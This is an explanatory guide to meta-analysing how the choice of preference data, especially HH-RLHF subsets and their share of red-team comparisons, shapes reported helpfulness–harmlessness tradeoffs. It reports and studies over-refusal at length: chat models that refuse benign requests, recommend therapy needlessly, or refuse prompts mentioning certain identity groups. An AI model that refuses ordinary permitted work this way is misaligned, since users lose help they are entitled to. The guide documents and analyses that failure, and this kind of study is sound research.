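# How the choice of preference data affects reported tradeoffs between helpfulness and harmlessness: a guide to meta-analysis

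## Background: preference data, safety tradeoffs and meta-analysis

A chatbot starts as a language model that learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers later adjust its behaviour through preference training, which uses comparisons that each consist of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better response. A preference dataset is a collection of these comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced HH-RLHF, one of the most widely used preference datasets. It has one part for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

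Researchers who invent a training method often test it on the preference dataset HH-RLHF. They report how much more helpful or harmless the method makes a model, and how much of one quality the model loses as it gains the other. But they may train on only one part of the dataset, or on a filtered version, and still call it HH-RLHF. When results differ between two such papers, the cause may be mostly the data rather than the methods. Meta-analysis, which statistically combines results from separate studies, is the usual tool for finding the sources of such differences.

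### How a preference pair trains a model

Suppose a user asks how to stop a frozen program. One response gives the right command, the other recommends buying a new computer, and a human rater marks the command as better. To learn from labels like this one, developers often train a reward model, which reads a prompt together with a response and returns a single number. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The Bradley-Terry model connects scores to labels. In it, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

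$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training makes the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to lowering this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the reward model gives the label a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. With equal scores the loss is 0.69. If the rejected response scores 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13 and the update to the reward model is larger.

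Only differences between scores matter in the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 3 in one paper and 5 in another can't be used to rank the two models. More important here, the formula has no term for helpfulness or harmlessness, so a reward model learns about both only from the preference pairs.

Bai and colleagues then used the reward model to train the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. Bai and colleagues used the preference data both to train the reward model and as a source of 137,000 PPO prompts (a language model wrote another 369,000). Two teams could use the same reward model and still train on different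 prompts.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a language model can learn from the pairs directly, with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_c) - s(y_r)]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of a response under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a fixed reference model, usually the starting point, and $\beta$ controls how closely the trained model stays to that reference. This is the same Bradley-Terry loss, with the score replaced by $s(y)$, the change in how likely a response has become, multiplied by $\beta$. PPO generates new responses during training, while standard DPO trains only on the ones in the dataset,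 so the two might produce different models from the same comparisons.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and over-refusal

A good assistant declines to tell a user how to kill a person but explains how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The refusal is an example of harmlessness, which means not assisting with harm or producing abusive content. The explanation is an example of helpfulness, which means giving a useful answer. Refusing the Python question would be over-refusal, which means refusing a request that is safe to answer.

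The contrast comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test suite with 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts made by slightly editing the safe ones. Refusal of safe requests was a familiar problem at the time. Lambert reproduces an exchange in which an early chat model refused to help kill a Linux process, saying it should not harm processes "or any other living being".

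A worthless model can look ideal if it is judged only by its refusal rate on unsafe prompts or only by its over-refusal rate. For example, a program that prints "I can't help with that" whatever the user types refuses all 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, a perfect score for harmlessness. It also refuses all 250 safe prompts, so its over-refusal rate is 100% and it helps nobody. A model that complies with everything has an over-refusal rate of 0% but refuses none of the unsafe prompts.

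Training on harmlessness comparisons alone can produce a reward model that almost always prefers refusal. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models on only the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and tested them on pairs of responses to XSTest prompts. The reward models scored the correct response higher 98.7% of the time when refusal was correct, but only 5.8% of the time when answering was correct.

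Bai and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in 2022. Some of their early models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They reasoned that a flat refusal probably scores very well on a prompt written to provoke harm, and that a model can learn to refuse more easily than it can learn to be useful. They partly fixed the problem by changing the data, using a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

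In a tradeoff, a change that improves one quality worsens the other. But a finished model that refuses fewer benign prompts does not necessarily comply with more toxic ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 models with downloadable weights. It found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the over-refusal rate (the share of benign prompts that a model refuses) and the harmful compliance rate (the share of toxic prompts that draw unsafe content). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of benign prompts and produced unsafe content for 0.3% of toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.3% and produced unsafe content for 29.7%. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both (0.8% and 0.2%), and Airavata-7B had high rates of both (40.7% and 11.7%).

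These 21 models differ in size, pretraining, data and method, so the lack of correlation doesn't rule out a tradeoff within any one training run. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that every gain in safety reduces usefulness by a fixed amount.

Studies also measure helpfulness and harmlessness differently. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) counts compliance with safe prompts as helpfulness and refusal of unsafe prompts as harmlessness. Under the XSTest rules, a direct attempt to answer counts as compliance even if the answer is wrong. Bai and colleagues instead asked crowdworkers which of two models' responses they preferred, and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. A model could improve on either measure of helpfulness without improving on the other.

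### Three invented papers

The vocabulary of meta-analysis is easiest to learn from a small example, such as three hypothetical papers that each compare a new training method with plain DPO. All three report training on HH-RLHF, and each tests both of its models on 200 safe prompts and counts the refusals. The papers differ in their harmless share, the fraction of training comparisons labelled for harmlessness.

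| Invented paper | Harmless share | DPO refuses | New method refuses | Log odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 60 of 200 | 30 of 200 | −0.89 | −1.38 to −0.40 |
| 2 | 45% | 50 of 200 | 28 of 200 | −0.72 | −1.23 to −0.20 |
| 3 | 10% | 20 of 200 | 22 of 200 | 0.11 | −0.53 to 0.75 |

An effect size is a result on a scale that allows comparison between studies. The table uses the log odds ratio. In paper 1, the odds of refusal are 60 to 140, or 0.43, under DPO and 30 to 170, or 0.18, under the new method. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.41, and the natural logarithm of 0.41 is −0.89. Zero means no difference, and a negative number means that the new method over-refuses less. The logarithm puts a halving and a doubling of the odds at equal distances from zero.

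A different set of 200 prompts would have given somewhat different counts. This chance variation is called sampling error. The standard error measures its typical size, which is 0.25 for paper 1, and the square of the standard error is the sampling variance. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions. The intervals in the table treat the two models' answers as independent, which is only roughly right when both models get the same prompts. They also leave out the variation from training, since training the same model again on the same data with a different random seed gives a slightly different model. Partly for this reason, Tanwar and Atanasova used three seeds, which brought their total to 54 reward models.

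A pooled effect is a weighted average across studies, and the weights usually favour precise ones. For the three invented papers it is −0.59, which describes paper 3 poorly. If all three had the same true effect, sampling error would spread their estimates this widely only about one time in twenty. The alternative is that the true effects differ, which is called heterogeneity. A common-effect model assumes there is no heterogeneity, while a random-effects model assumes that true effects vary around an average with variance $\tau^2$. $I^2$ estimates the share of the observed variation that comes from heterogeneity rather than sampling error. It is about two thirds for these papers, but an $I^2$ from only three studies is not very reliable.

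A moderator is a recorded feature of a study that may explain why its effect differs from those of other studies. Harmless share is the obvious candidate here because the new method helps where there is a lot of harmlessness data and has no effect where there is little. This dependence of the method's effect on the data is called an interaction. Meta-regression, a regression of effect sizes on moderators, estimates how much effects change with a moderator. The variation that the moderators don't explain is called residual heterogeneity.

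Suppose, however, that paper 3 also used a much larger model than the others. Then harmless share and model size are confounded (they vary together), and we cannot tell from three papers which of them matters. Many other features could also be confounded with harmless share. In 2023 Röttger and colleagues found that removing the original system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) from one Llama 2 model cut its full refusals of safe prompts from 38% to 14%, with no retraining. Al Hasan and Biswas found that the choice of language model to grade the responses had little effect on measured over-refusal but a substantial effect on measured harmful compliance.

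Effects are dependent when they share data or a model, as when one paper compares five methods with the same DPO baseline. If that baseline scores too high or too low by chance, the error distorts all five comparisons, so treating them as five independent studies overstates the evidence. Publication bias arises when favourable results are published more often than unfavourable ones. It is a concern in any literature where most authors test their own methods.

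In the table, plain DPO over-refuses on 30% of prompts in paper 1, while the new method, trained on the same comparisons, over-refuses on 15%. In paper 3, plain DPO over-refuses on only 10%, so comparing raw percentages across the two papers would make plain DPO look better than the new method.

### The question

Of the differences between published results on helpfulness and harmlessness, how much follows the training data and how much follows the method being tested?

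"Results" can mean the level that a trained model reaches, such as an over-refusal rate of 30%, or a method's advantage over its baseline within a paper, such as a log odds ratio of −0.89. Preference data can affect both. An estimate of how much they do so describes a particular collection of studies, so it has to specify those studies and the range of data and methods they cover. If every team had trained on identical comparisons, for example, the data would explain none of the variation in results, however strong their influence.

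The share from data is likely to be large. In 2024 Chehbouni and colleagues applied the same DPO procedure to GPT-2 Large twice. The model refused 0.1% of both the safe and the unsafe prompts in XSTest when trained on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, but 34% of the safe prompts and 61% of the unsafe ones when trained on the full dataset. They chose GPT-2, a small, old model, because it had no earlier safety training that could blur the result. The gap may well be narrower in a model that starts with some. Later experiments by Tanwar and Atanasova also found large differences in behaviour between reward models that had the same starting model and loss but were trained on different parts of HH-RLHF.

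Even the best settings for a single method can depend on the qualities being traded off. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained models that users can steer between competing objectives, and varied how often each mix of objectives came up in training. Concentrating on balanced mixes was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it failed for humour and helpfulness, where concentrating on lopsided mixes worked better.

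Lambert says that the choice among DPO-like algorithms matters far less than the initial model and the data. He also reports that reinforcement learning slightly outperformed DPO in several comparisons. His view of what matters is an informed judgement about model quality in general. He does not estimate how much of the variation in safety results each factor explains, though harmlessness data would be expected to matter most for those results.

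Searches up to early December 2026 found no published meta-analysis that gives the number, but they were not exhaustive, so one may exist. The closest work is a survey by Chehbouni and colleagues of 100 prominent papers that cite the original HH-RLHF work. They recorded why each paper cited it, whether it used the dataset and how it discussed the tradeoff. Half of the papers mentioned the tradeoff or an "alignment tax" as a consequence of making models safer, whereas Bai and colleagues had presented it as a possible limitation of their data. Because the survey did not extract effect sizes, it shows how researchers discuss the tradeoff but does not establish its causes.

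For now, any answer requires combining separate experiments, some of which vary the data and hold the method fixed, while others do the reverse. To combine them, a meta-analyst needs to know which preference comparisons each team used, and the dataset's name alone is not enough to determine this.

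## Establishing which data a study trained on

HH-RLHF has several parts, which Anthropic collected from different models and under two different sets of instructions.

### How Anthropic collected HH-RLHF

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a language model that offered two responses at every turn. The worker picked one, and the conversation continued from there. For the helpfulness data, they asked workers to request help with any text-based task and to pick the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they asked workers to red-team the model, which means attacking it to find its faults, and to pick the more *harmful* response.

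Suppose a worker asks for help planning a bank robbery. Response A suggests a quiet time of day, response B declines, and the worker clicks on A. To make a harmlessness label, the developers reverse the click, labelling B as chosen and A as rejected. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe this step in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They trained a reward model to predict which responses the red team found less harmful, so a low score means a harmful response.

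The chosen response in this data is only the less harmful of two, and both may be bad. The conversation then continues from the more harmful response, so the next comparison starts from a chat that has already gone wrong. Bai and colleagues believed this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised other teams to continue conversations from the better response instead.

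Workers also marked how strongly they preferred one response to the other. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, so HH-RLHF has no ties.

The data came from three rounds of collection. In the base round, the responses came from a 52-billion-parameter model trained to behave as if it had been given a long prompt with example conversations. In the rejection-sampling round, the model usually wrote 16 responses, and a reward model trained on the base data selected the best ones to show to the worker. In the online round, workers talked to a series of models already trained with reinforcement learning, which the team updated about once a week for five weeks. Red-teaming took place almost entirely in the base round.

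*CLHA* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists how many comparisons the public release contains. The table shows these counts next to the rounded ones from the original paper.

| Subset | Original paper | Released for training | Released for testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless-base | 42,000 | 42,537 | 2,312 |
| Helpful-base | 44,000 | 43,835 | 2,354 |
| Helpful-rejection-sampled | 52,000 | 52,421 | 2,749 |
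| Helpful-online | 22,000 | 22,007 | 1,137 |
| Harmless-rejection-sampled | 2,000 | none listed | none listed |

The original counts closely match the released training counts, except for the 2,000 rejection-sampled red-team comparisons. Anthropic states in its repository description that the harmlessness data come only from its base models, so these 2,000 are apparently missing from the release. If so, nobody outside the company can reproduce the original training mix exactly, though the difference is small.

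A conversation typically yields about four comparisons, so the 42,000 in harmless-base probably come from about 10,000 conversations. Comparisons from the same conversation share most of their text, so the subset holds less independent information than 42,000 unrelated comparisons would.

### Harmless shares from 0% to 100%

The full release has a harmless share of about one quarter:

$$\frac{42{,}537}{42{,}537 + 43{,}835 + 52{,}421 + 22{,}007} = \frac{42{,}537}{160{,}800} \approx 26\%$$

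Fang and colleagues trained on this mix, with all four subsets merged. They also built a second version by adding a ChatGPT response to every prompt. The harmless share stays at 26% in that version, but a third of the responses come from a much stronger model, so the share doesn't fully describe the data.

At the other extreme, *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) used only the harmlessness comparisons, so the share is 100%. The paper compared ordinary training with LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing a model's original weights and training a small set of added ones. Its abstract mentions "harmless/helpful response generation", and its main results table has adjacent harmlessness and helpfulness columns. With ordinary training, the harmless rate was 96.6% and the helpfulness win rate was 63.0%. The corresponding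 figures with LoRA were 98.2% and 61.3%.

The two columns describe different models, so they don't measure a tradeoff and can't show that LoRA makes a model slightly safer but slightly less helpful. For helpfulness, the team trained on Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit comments, and used none of Anthropic's helpfulness data. The LoRA settings also differ. The 98.2% comes from the smallest set of added weights they tried, and the 61.3% comes from the largest.

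Using both base subsets gives a harmless share of about one half. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, list 35,908 harmless and 34,873 helpful training comparisons after removing samples longer than 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The harmless share is therefore 51%. They call the subsets "Harmless" and "Helpful" and don't use the word "base" in their description, so readers have to infer the source from the counts. If the helpful comparisons came from helpful-base, the filter removed 20% of them, which is close to the 16% it removed from the harmless subset. If they came from all three helpful subsets, it removed 71%. If they came from the rejection-sampled subset alone, it removed a third, which is possible but fits less well.

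Before the length filter, the two base subsets have a harmless share of 49%. The filter changed this share by less than two points here, but a length limit mostly removes long answers and comparisons from late in a conversation, which include all the earlier turns.

Afzali and colleagues also trained on each subset separately, so one paper contains shares of 100%, 51% and 0%. The choice of data affects the apparent benefit of their method, which uses a small model to label comparisons and then trains a larger one on the 30% of labels about which the small model was most confident. They measured how often a separate reward model preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model it was trained from. For the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, the gain over training with human labels was 5.5 percentage points on the harmless data, 4.3 on the helpful data and 9.5 on both together.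 Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the spread may be noise, but a meta-analyst who copies one of these gains still needs to record the corresponding share.

A share of 0% also occurs when a team wants a helpful model for comparison. Bai and colleagues trained such models themselves, and the GPT-2 experiment by Chehbouni and colleagues included one.

| Training data | Harmless | Helpful | Harmless share |
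| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless-base only (Sidahmed and colleagues) | 42,537 | 0 | 100% |
| Both base subsets after a length filter (Afzali and colleagues) | 35,908 | 34,873 | 51% |
| All four subsets (Fang and colleagues) | 42,537 | 118,263 | 26% |
| The three helpful subsets only | 0 | 118,263 | 0% |

The first row uses the released count. Sidahmed and colleagues give a rounded figure of 42,000.

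Anthropic's original paper covers nearly the same range of harmless shares. Most of its results come from what it calls the static dataset, which combines the base and rejection-sampled rounds and has a harmless share of about 31%. The final models also used the online data, which lowers the share to about 27%. "We followed Bai et al." therefore doesn't sufficiently describe a training set either.

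All of these percentages count comparisons, but some methods give comparisons unequal influence. Afzali and colleagues proposed multiplying each comparison's loss by a confidence weight between 0 and 1. If the average weight were 0.6 for harmless comparisons and 0.4 for helpful ones, the harmless comparisons would carry about 61% of the total weight, although they make up only 51% of the data. Fang and colleagues used a loss in which one part trains the model to imitate the chosen responses, and they switched that part off for chosen responses that a reward model scored below zero. In both cases the reported share describes the data that went into the method, and the effective mix might be different.

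### The red-team transcripts

Anthropic keeps a second dataset in the same public repository. It contains 38,961 transcripts of red-team attacks, which Ganguli and colleagues collected from 324 crowdworkers. The workers attacked models of three sizes, with four kinds of training or safety measures.

Each record has the text of one conversation, the model's size and type, an automatic harmlessness score, and the worker's rating, from 0 to 4, of how well the attack succeeded. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts also has topic tags. The records omit the alternative response that the worker saw at each turn, so the transcripts are not preference comparisons and cannot be used to reconstruct them.

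The two datasets are still closely related. Ganguli and colleagues trained their harmlessness reward model on comparisons from attacks on a prompted 52-billion-parameter model, and 17,739 of the transcripts are of attacks on that model, so many conversations probably appear in both datasets in different forms.

Ganguli and colleagues published the transcripts so that researchers could study what successful attacks look like, automate red-teaming, build classifiers for harmful text and test ways of reducing harm. They warn against using the data to train models that produce more harmful responses. This could easily happen by accident, because the conversations continued from whichever response the worker found more harmful, and a model trained to imitate the assistant's side would learn from those responses.

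Some papers nevertheless refer to the transcripts by the name of the preference data. In *ITERALIGN*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024) list "Anthropic hh-rlhf" among their datasets, but they cite Ganguli and colleagues and give the number of transcripts as 38,961. They used red-teaming data to find prompts that a model handled badly. GPT-4 then wrote principles to address the failures, the model revised its responses using those principles, and the team trained it on the revisions without using any preference labels.

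Such a study has no harmless share. Entering 100% because its prompts are adversarial would group it with the experiment by Sidahmed and colleagues, although the two studies' training data had almost nothing in common.

### PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback

Each comparison in HH-RLHF has one label, for either helpfulness or harmlessness. Other popular datasets are structured differently, so the share of harmlessness comparisons is hard to apply to them.

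PKU-SafeRLHF has separate helpfulness and safety labels for the same responses. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a version called PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries. Each entry has a prompt, two responses, a label for which response is more helpful, and a label for whether each response is safe. The more helpful response can be the unsafe one. If a user asks how to pick a neighbour's lock, clear instructions are more helpful than a refusal, so plain DPO on the helpfulness labels would train the model to give the instructions.

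Nguyen and colleagues changed the pairs before training. When the more helpful response was unsafe and the other one was safe, they swapped the labels, so that the safe response became the chosen one. When both were unsafe, they dropped the pair. They derived these rules from a reward with a penalty for unsafe responses:

$$r_{\text{safe}}(x, y) = r(x, y) - C\,s(x, y)$$

Here $r$ is the helpfulness reward, $s$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and $C$ is the size of the penalty. If the lock-picking instructions score 2 points higher than the refusal on helpfulness and $C$ is 5, their advantage becomes 2 − 5 = −3, so the refusal ranks higher. With a large enough $C$, the ranking reverses in every pair of this kind. A very large $C$ made training numerically unstable, so the team swapped the labels directly and kept a moderate penalty in the loss.

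Two studies can train on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K but teach opposite preferences for the same pair if one of them swaps the labels. If a study swaps labels for its new method but trains the DPO baseline on the original ones, the comparison changes both the data and the loss, and the reported advantage mixes the two effects. A meta-analyst should find out which labels the baseline received and how many pairs remained after any were dropped.

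UltraFeedback contains ratings, from which teams construct preference pairs. According to Afzali and colleagues, who used it alongside HH-RLHF, it has 64,000 prompts, each with four responses written by a variety of models. GPT-4 scored every response on criteria such as helpfulness and honesty. Before training on preferences, a team has to decide how to combine the criteria and which of the six possible pairs per prompt to use. A widely used binarized version has one pair per prompt, based on the scores, but other teams may make different pairs from the same ratings.

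UltraFeedback has no separate harmlessness subset, so it is more accurate to leave the harmlessness share blank and name the rating criteria. Entering 0% would be misleading, because some of the prompts may involve safety and GPT-4 may have given careful answers higher scores.

### Where to look

The first place to look is the paper itself, including the citation and link attached to the dataset's name. The citation to Ganguli and the figure of 38,961 in Chen and colleagues' paper are enough to identify the transcripts. Any count is useful, because the totals for HH-RLHF are distinctive. A training set of 160,800 comparisons means all four subsets, 118,263 means the three helpful ones, and 86,372 means both base subsets without a filter.

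The detail that settles which data a study used is often in the appendix. Sidahmed and colleagues name the "Harmlessness" dataset in their main text, but state only in the appendix that they did not experiment with Anthropic's helpfulness data. In the same passage, they mistakenly write that workers chose the more harmless response of each pair, when workers chose the more harmful one. The final labels have the same meaning either way, but a reader who relied on this description would misunderstand how the conversations developed. The team that collected the data is a safer source on the collection process.

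A paper's main text and appendix can also disagree. In their main text, Afzali and colleagues equate 20% of HH-RLHF with 34,000 samples, which implies a total of 170,000, close to the 169,352 training and test comparisons in the whole release. In their appendix, the total is 70,781 training comparisons, 20% of which would be about 14,000. The harmless share would therefore be about 26% based on the main text and 51% based on the appendix. They also write in the main text that they removed samples with fewer than 512 tokens, but in the appendix that they removed those with more. The appendix is more credible on both points, since it gives exact counts for each subset, and a filter that removed short samples would probably have left very few of these chats. The record should note that preferring the appendix is a judgement.

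Reading the code can settle such conflicts. The line that loads the data usually shows whether a team used harmless-base, several subsets or the whole dataset, and the lines after it show any filters, swaps or random splits. Splits can also reduce the amount of training data. Afzali and colleagues reserved 30% of the 70,781 comparisons for the small labelling model, so their larger model trained on about 49,500, even when it used human labels. However, authors sometimes change their code after publication, and the default settings may not be those used for the published results.

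The next thing to check is the dataset version. When Bai and colleagues published their paper in 2022, the repository had only the helpfulness data, and they promised to add the harmlessness data later. A team that downloaded everything then got a harmless share of 0%. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the suffix "30K" is part of the version and belongs in the record, along with the download date if the paper reports one.

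If all of this fails, the remaining option is to ask the authors which subsets they loaded and how many comparisons from each remained after filtering, and to ask the same about the baseline. Asking only which dataset they used will probably get the same ambiguous name. Without an answer, the harmless share is unknown and should stay blank, because all four values in the table above are plausible for a paper that mentions only HH-RLHF.

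## Measuring the effect of the share of red-team data

Failing to report the share of red-team data is a problem only if the share changes results. Testing this requires an experiment that varies the share and holds the rest of the training fixed. Bai and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2022.

### The mixture experiment

They trained reward models on eleven mixtures of comparisons, raising the share of red-team data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Every mixture had about 42,000 comparisons, the number of red-team comparisons available. At a share of 30%, a reward model was trained on 12,600 red-team comparisons and 29,400 helpful ones. Adding red-team data to a fixed helpful set would have increased both the share and the size of the dataset, and either change could have produced the results.

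They then tested each reward model on held-out comparisons of both kinds and counted how often it gave the chosen response the higher score, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Reward models trained on only one kind had accuracy far below 50% on the other, so their errors were systematic. Suppose a red-teamer asks how to forge a signature. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data gives the fuller answer a higher score, although that answer is labeled as the rejected one, and it will make the same mistake on the next red-team prompt.

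Training on both kinds of data fixed most of this problem, but the exact mixture mattered more for small models. For large models, the average of the two accuracies rose steeply once the mixture included a little of the missing kind, then stayed nearly flat. For small models, it rose gradually to a clearer peak in the middle. A meta-regression therefore needs an interaction between harmless share and model size, because a single slope for harmless share would describe some of the models badly.

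In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues kept the data and changed the weight of the red-team comparisons in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpful}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. If $\lambda = 1$ means that every comparison counts equally, this change raised the red-team comparisons' share of the total weight from about 31% to 82%, so the larger model lost little accuracy despite a large change in the effective mix.

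Because the total was fixed, adding red-team data left fewer helpfulness comparisons (4,200 at a share of 90%), which may explain some of the accuracy lost at high shares. The experiments also measured only how well reward models predict labels, not how often a finished chatbot refuses.

### Why models over-learned refusal

Bai and colleagues tried to explain the exaggerated caution of their early models by comparing the reward scores of a finished chatbot's responses with the scores of responses in the comparison data. The chatbot scored near the top of the data's range on red-team prompts but in the ordinary range on helpfulness prompts. They concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

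More red-team data of the same kind would not obviously help, since a model that already refuses flatly has little room to improve. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. Their data could hardly teach this because conversations continued from the more harmful response, so after the first turn the comparisons showed a model what to avoid but not how to answer a harmful request skillfully. They planned to have workers pick the best response instead, but early trials of a similar task went badly because workers who were trying to provoke harmful responses got confused when they also had to pick the least harmful one.

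Chehbouni and colleagues later examined the preferred responses in the harmlessness data. They read 400 conversations to develop categories, then annotated a random 10% of the 42,000 preferred conversations.

| Category | Meaning | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable | The assistant declines for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | The assistant fails, for example by misunderstanding, repeating the question or writing nonsense | 44.5% |
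| Harmful | The assistant answers the harmful request or expresses harmful opinions, but the alternative was worse | 43.7% |

With about 4,200 conversations, the sampling error for the first row is only around one percentage point either way. The annotators' judgement is a larger source of uncertainty, because the researchers did the annotation themselves and only one of them read each conversation. Even so, the acceptable share would have to be several times larger to change the conclusion. Some of the prompts are also harmless, such as one red-teamer's question about whether time flows only forward.

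How much the bad responses matter depends on the training method. A reward model learns from the difference between two responses, so it can still learn something valid when a mildly harmful response is preferred to a very harmful one. A model that learns by imitating the chosen responses copies the mild harm and the nonsense too. Many DPO pipelines, including the one Chehbouni and colleagues used in their own training experiment, start with a round of imitation.

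### Three models and three versions of HH-RLHF

Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models (GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B) on three versions of the data. One version had only the helpfulness comparisons, another was the full dataset, and the third left out every sample whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They trained each model to imitate the chosen responses for one pass through the data, then ran two passes of DPO with the same settings. They then generated 25 responses to every XSTest prompt and searched them for stock refusal phrases.

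| Base model | Training data | Refuses unsafe prompts | Refuses safe prompts | Separation $d$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | Helpful only | 0.08% | 0.10% | – |
| GPT-2 Large | Full | 61.24% | 33.74% | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Large | Filtered | 49.18% | 23.18% | 0.71 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 1.40% | 0.08% | – |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 44.24% | 16.00% | 0.85 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 39.34% | 17.17% | 0.68 |
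| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 0.98% | 0.13% | – |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 62.54% | 25.95% | 0.96 |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 59.30% | 21.41% | 1.03 |

The last column is an addition to their results and needs some explanation. Imagine that a model gives each prompt a danger score and refuses when the score passes a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off makes it refuse more of everything. Telling safe and unsafe prompts apart is a different skill, and signal detection theory measures it as the distance between the average scores of the two groups, in standard deviations:

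$$d = \Phi^{-1}(\text{refusal rate, unsafe}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{refusal rate, safe})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, and the formula assumes that both groups of scores are normal with equal spread. A $d$ of 0 means the model doesn't distinguish between the groups. The table omits $d$ for the helpful-only models because their refusal rates are so close to zero that $d$ is unstable.

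Adding the red-team data raised refusal of unsafe prompts from about 1% or less to between 44% and 63%, and refusal of safe prompts from almost nothing to between 16% and 34%. It also made the dataset larger, but the larger size is a poor explanation for the increase, because refusals were nearly absent without red-team comparisons. The experiment covers only two shares, 0% and about 26%, so it can't show whether 10% would have been enough.

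Filtering out identity terms reduced over-refusal in GPT-2 and OPT, but it also reduced refusal of unsafe prompts, and $d$ barely changed. For these two models, the filter seems to have shifted the cut-off for refusal without improving the ability to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. For Pythia, $d$ fell. The filter also shrank the dataset and may have changed the harmless share, so these results are weak evidence about identity terms in particular.

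Chehbouni and colleagues provide better evidence on that point with a second test, in which they inserted each identity term in turn into the 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". "Young" is more common in the helpfulness data, while terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the red-team data. A model can apparently learn to treat a word as a sign of danger because the word often appears in red-team data.

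The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of this model's outputs, compared with 0.1% for the helpful-only version. Some of this model's outputs apologised for not understanding the question, and a search for stock phrases can count such apologies as refusals. Some of the measured "harmlessness" is therefore probably incompetence that the model learned from the 44.5% of preferred responses in which the assistant failed.

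### Fifty-four reward models

In 2026, Tanwar and Atanasova studied reward models using a design close to the endpoints of the 2022 experiment. They trained six small models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from the SmolLM2 family, on helpful, harmless or mixed data, with three random seeds each. They reported that the mixed models often did worse than the specialists trained on one kind of data, and lost much of what those specialists had learned.

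They measure this loss by retention, which is the fraction of test items the mixed model gets right out of those that at least one of the two specialists gets right. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks, and ranged from 0.24 on one set of adversarial instructions to 0.96 on a standard chat comparison.

These averages sound low, but retention has an awkward baseline. Suppose all three models guess at random between two responses. At least one specialist will be right on 75% of items, and the mixed model will be right on half of those, so retention is 0.50. Two specialists with opposite habits cause a similar problem, because between them they are right about nearly everything. The accuracies are easier to interpret:

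| Task | Harmless only | Helpful only | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy chat comparisons (AlpacaEval) | 17.8% | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| Adversarial instructions (LLMBar, neighbour set) | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% |
| Dangerous requests, should refuse | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
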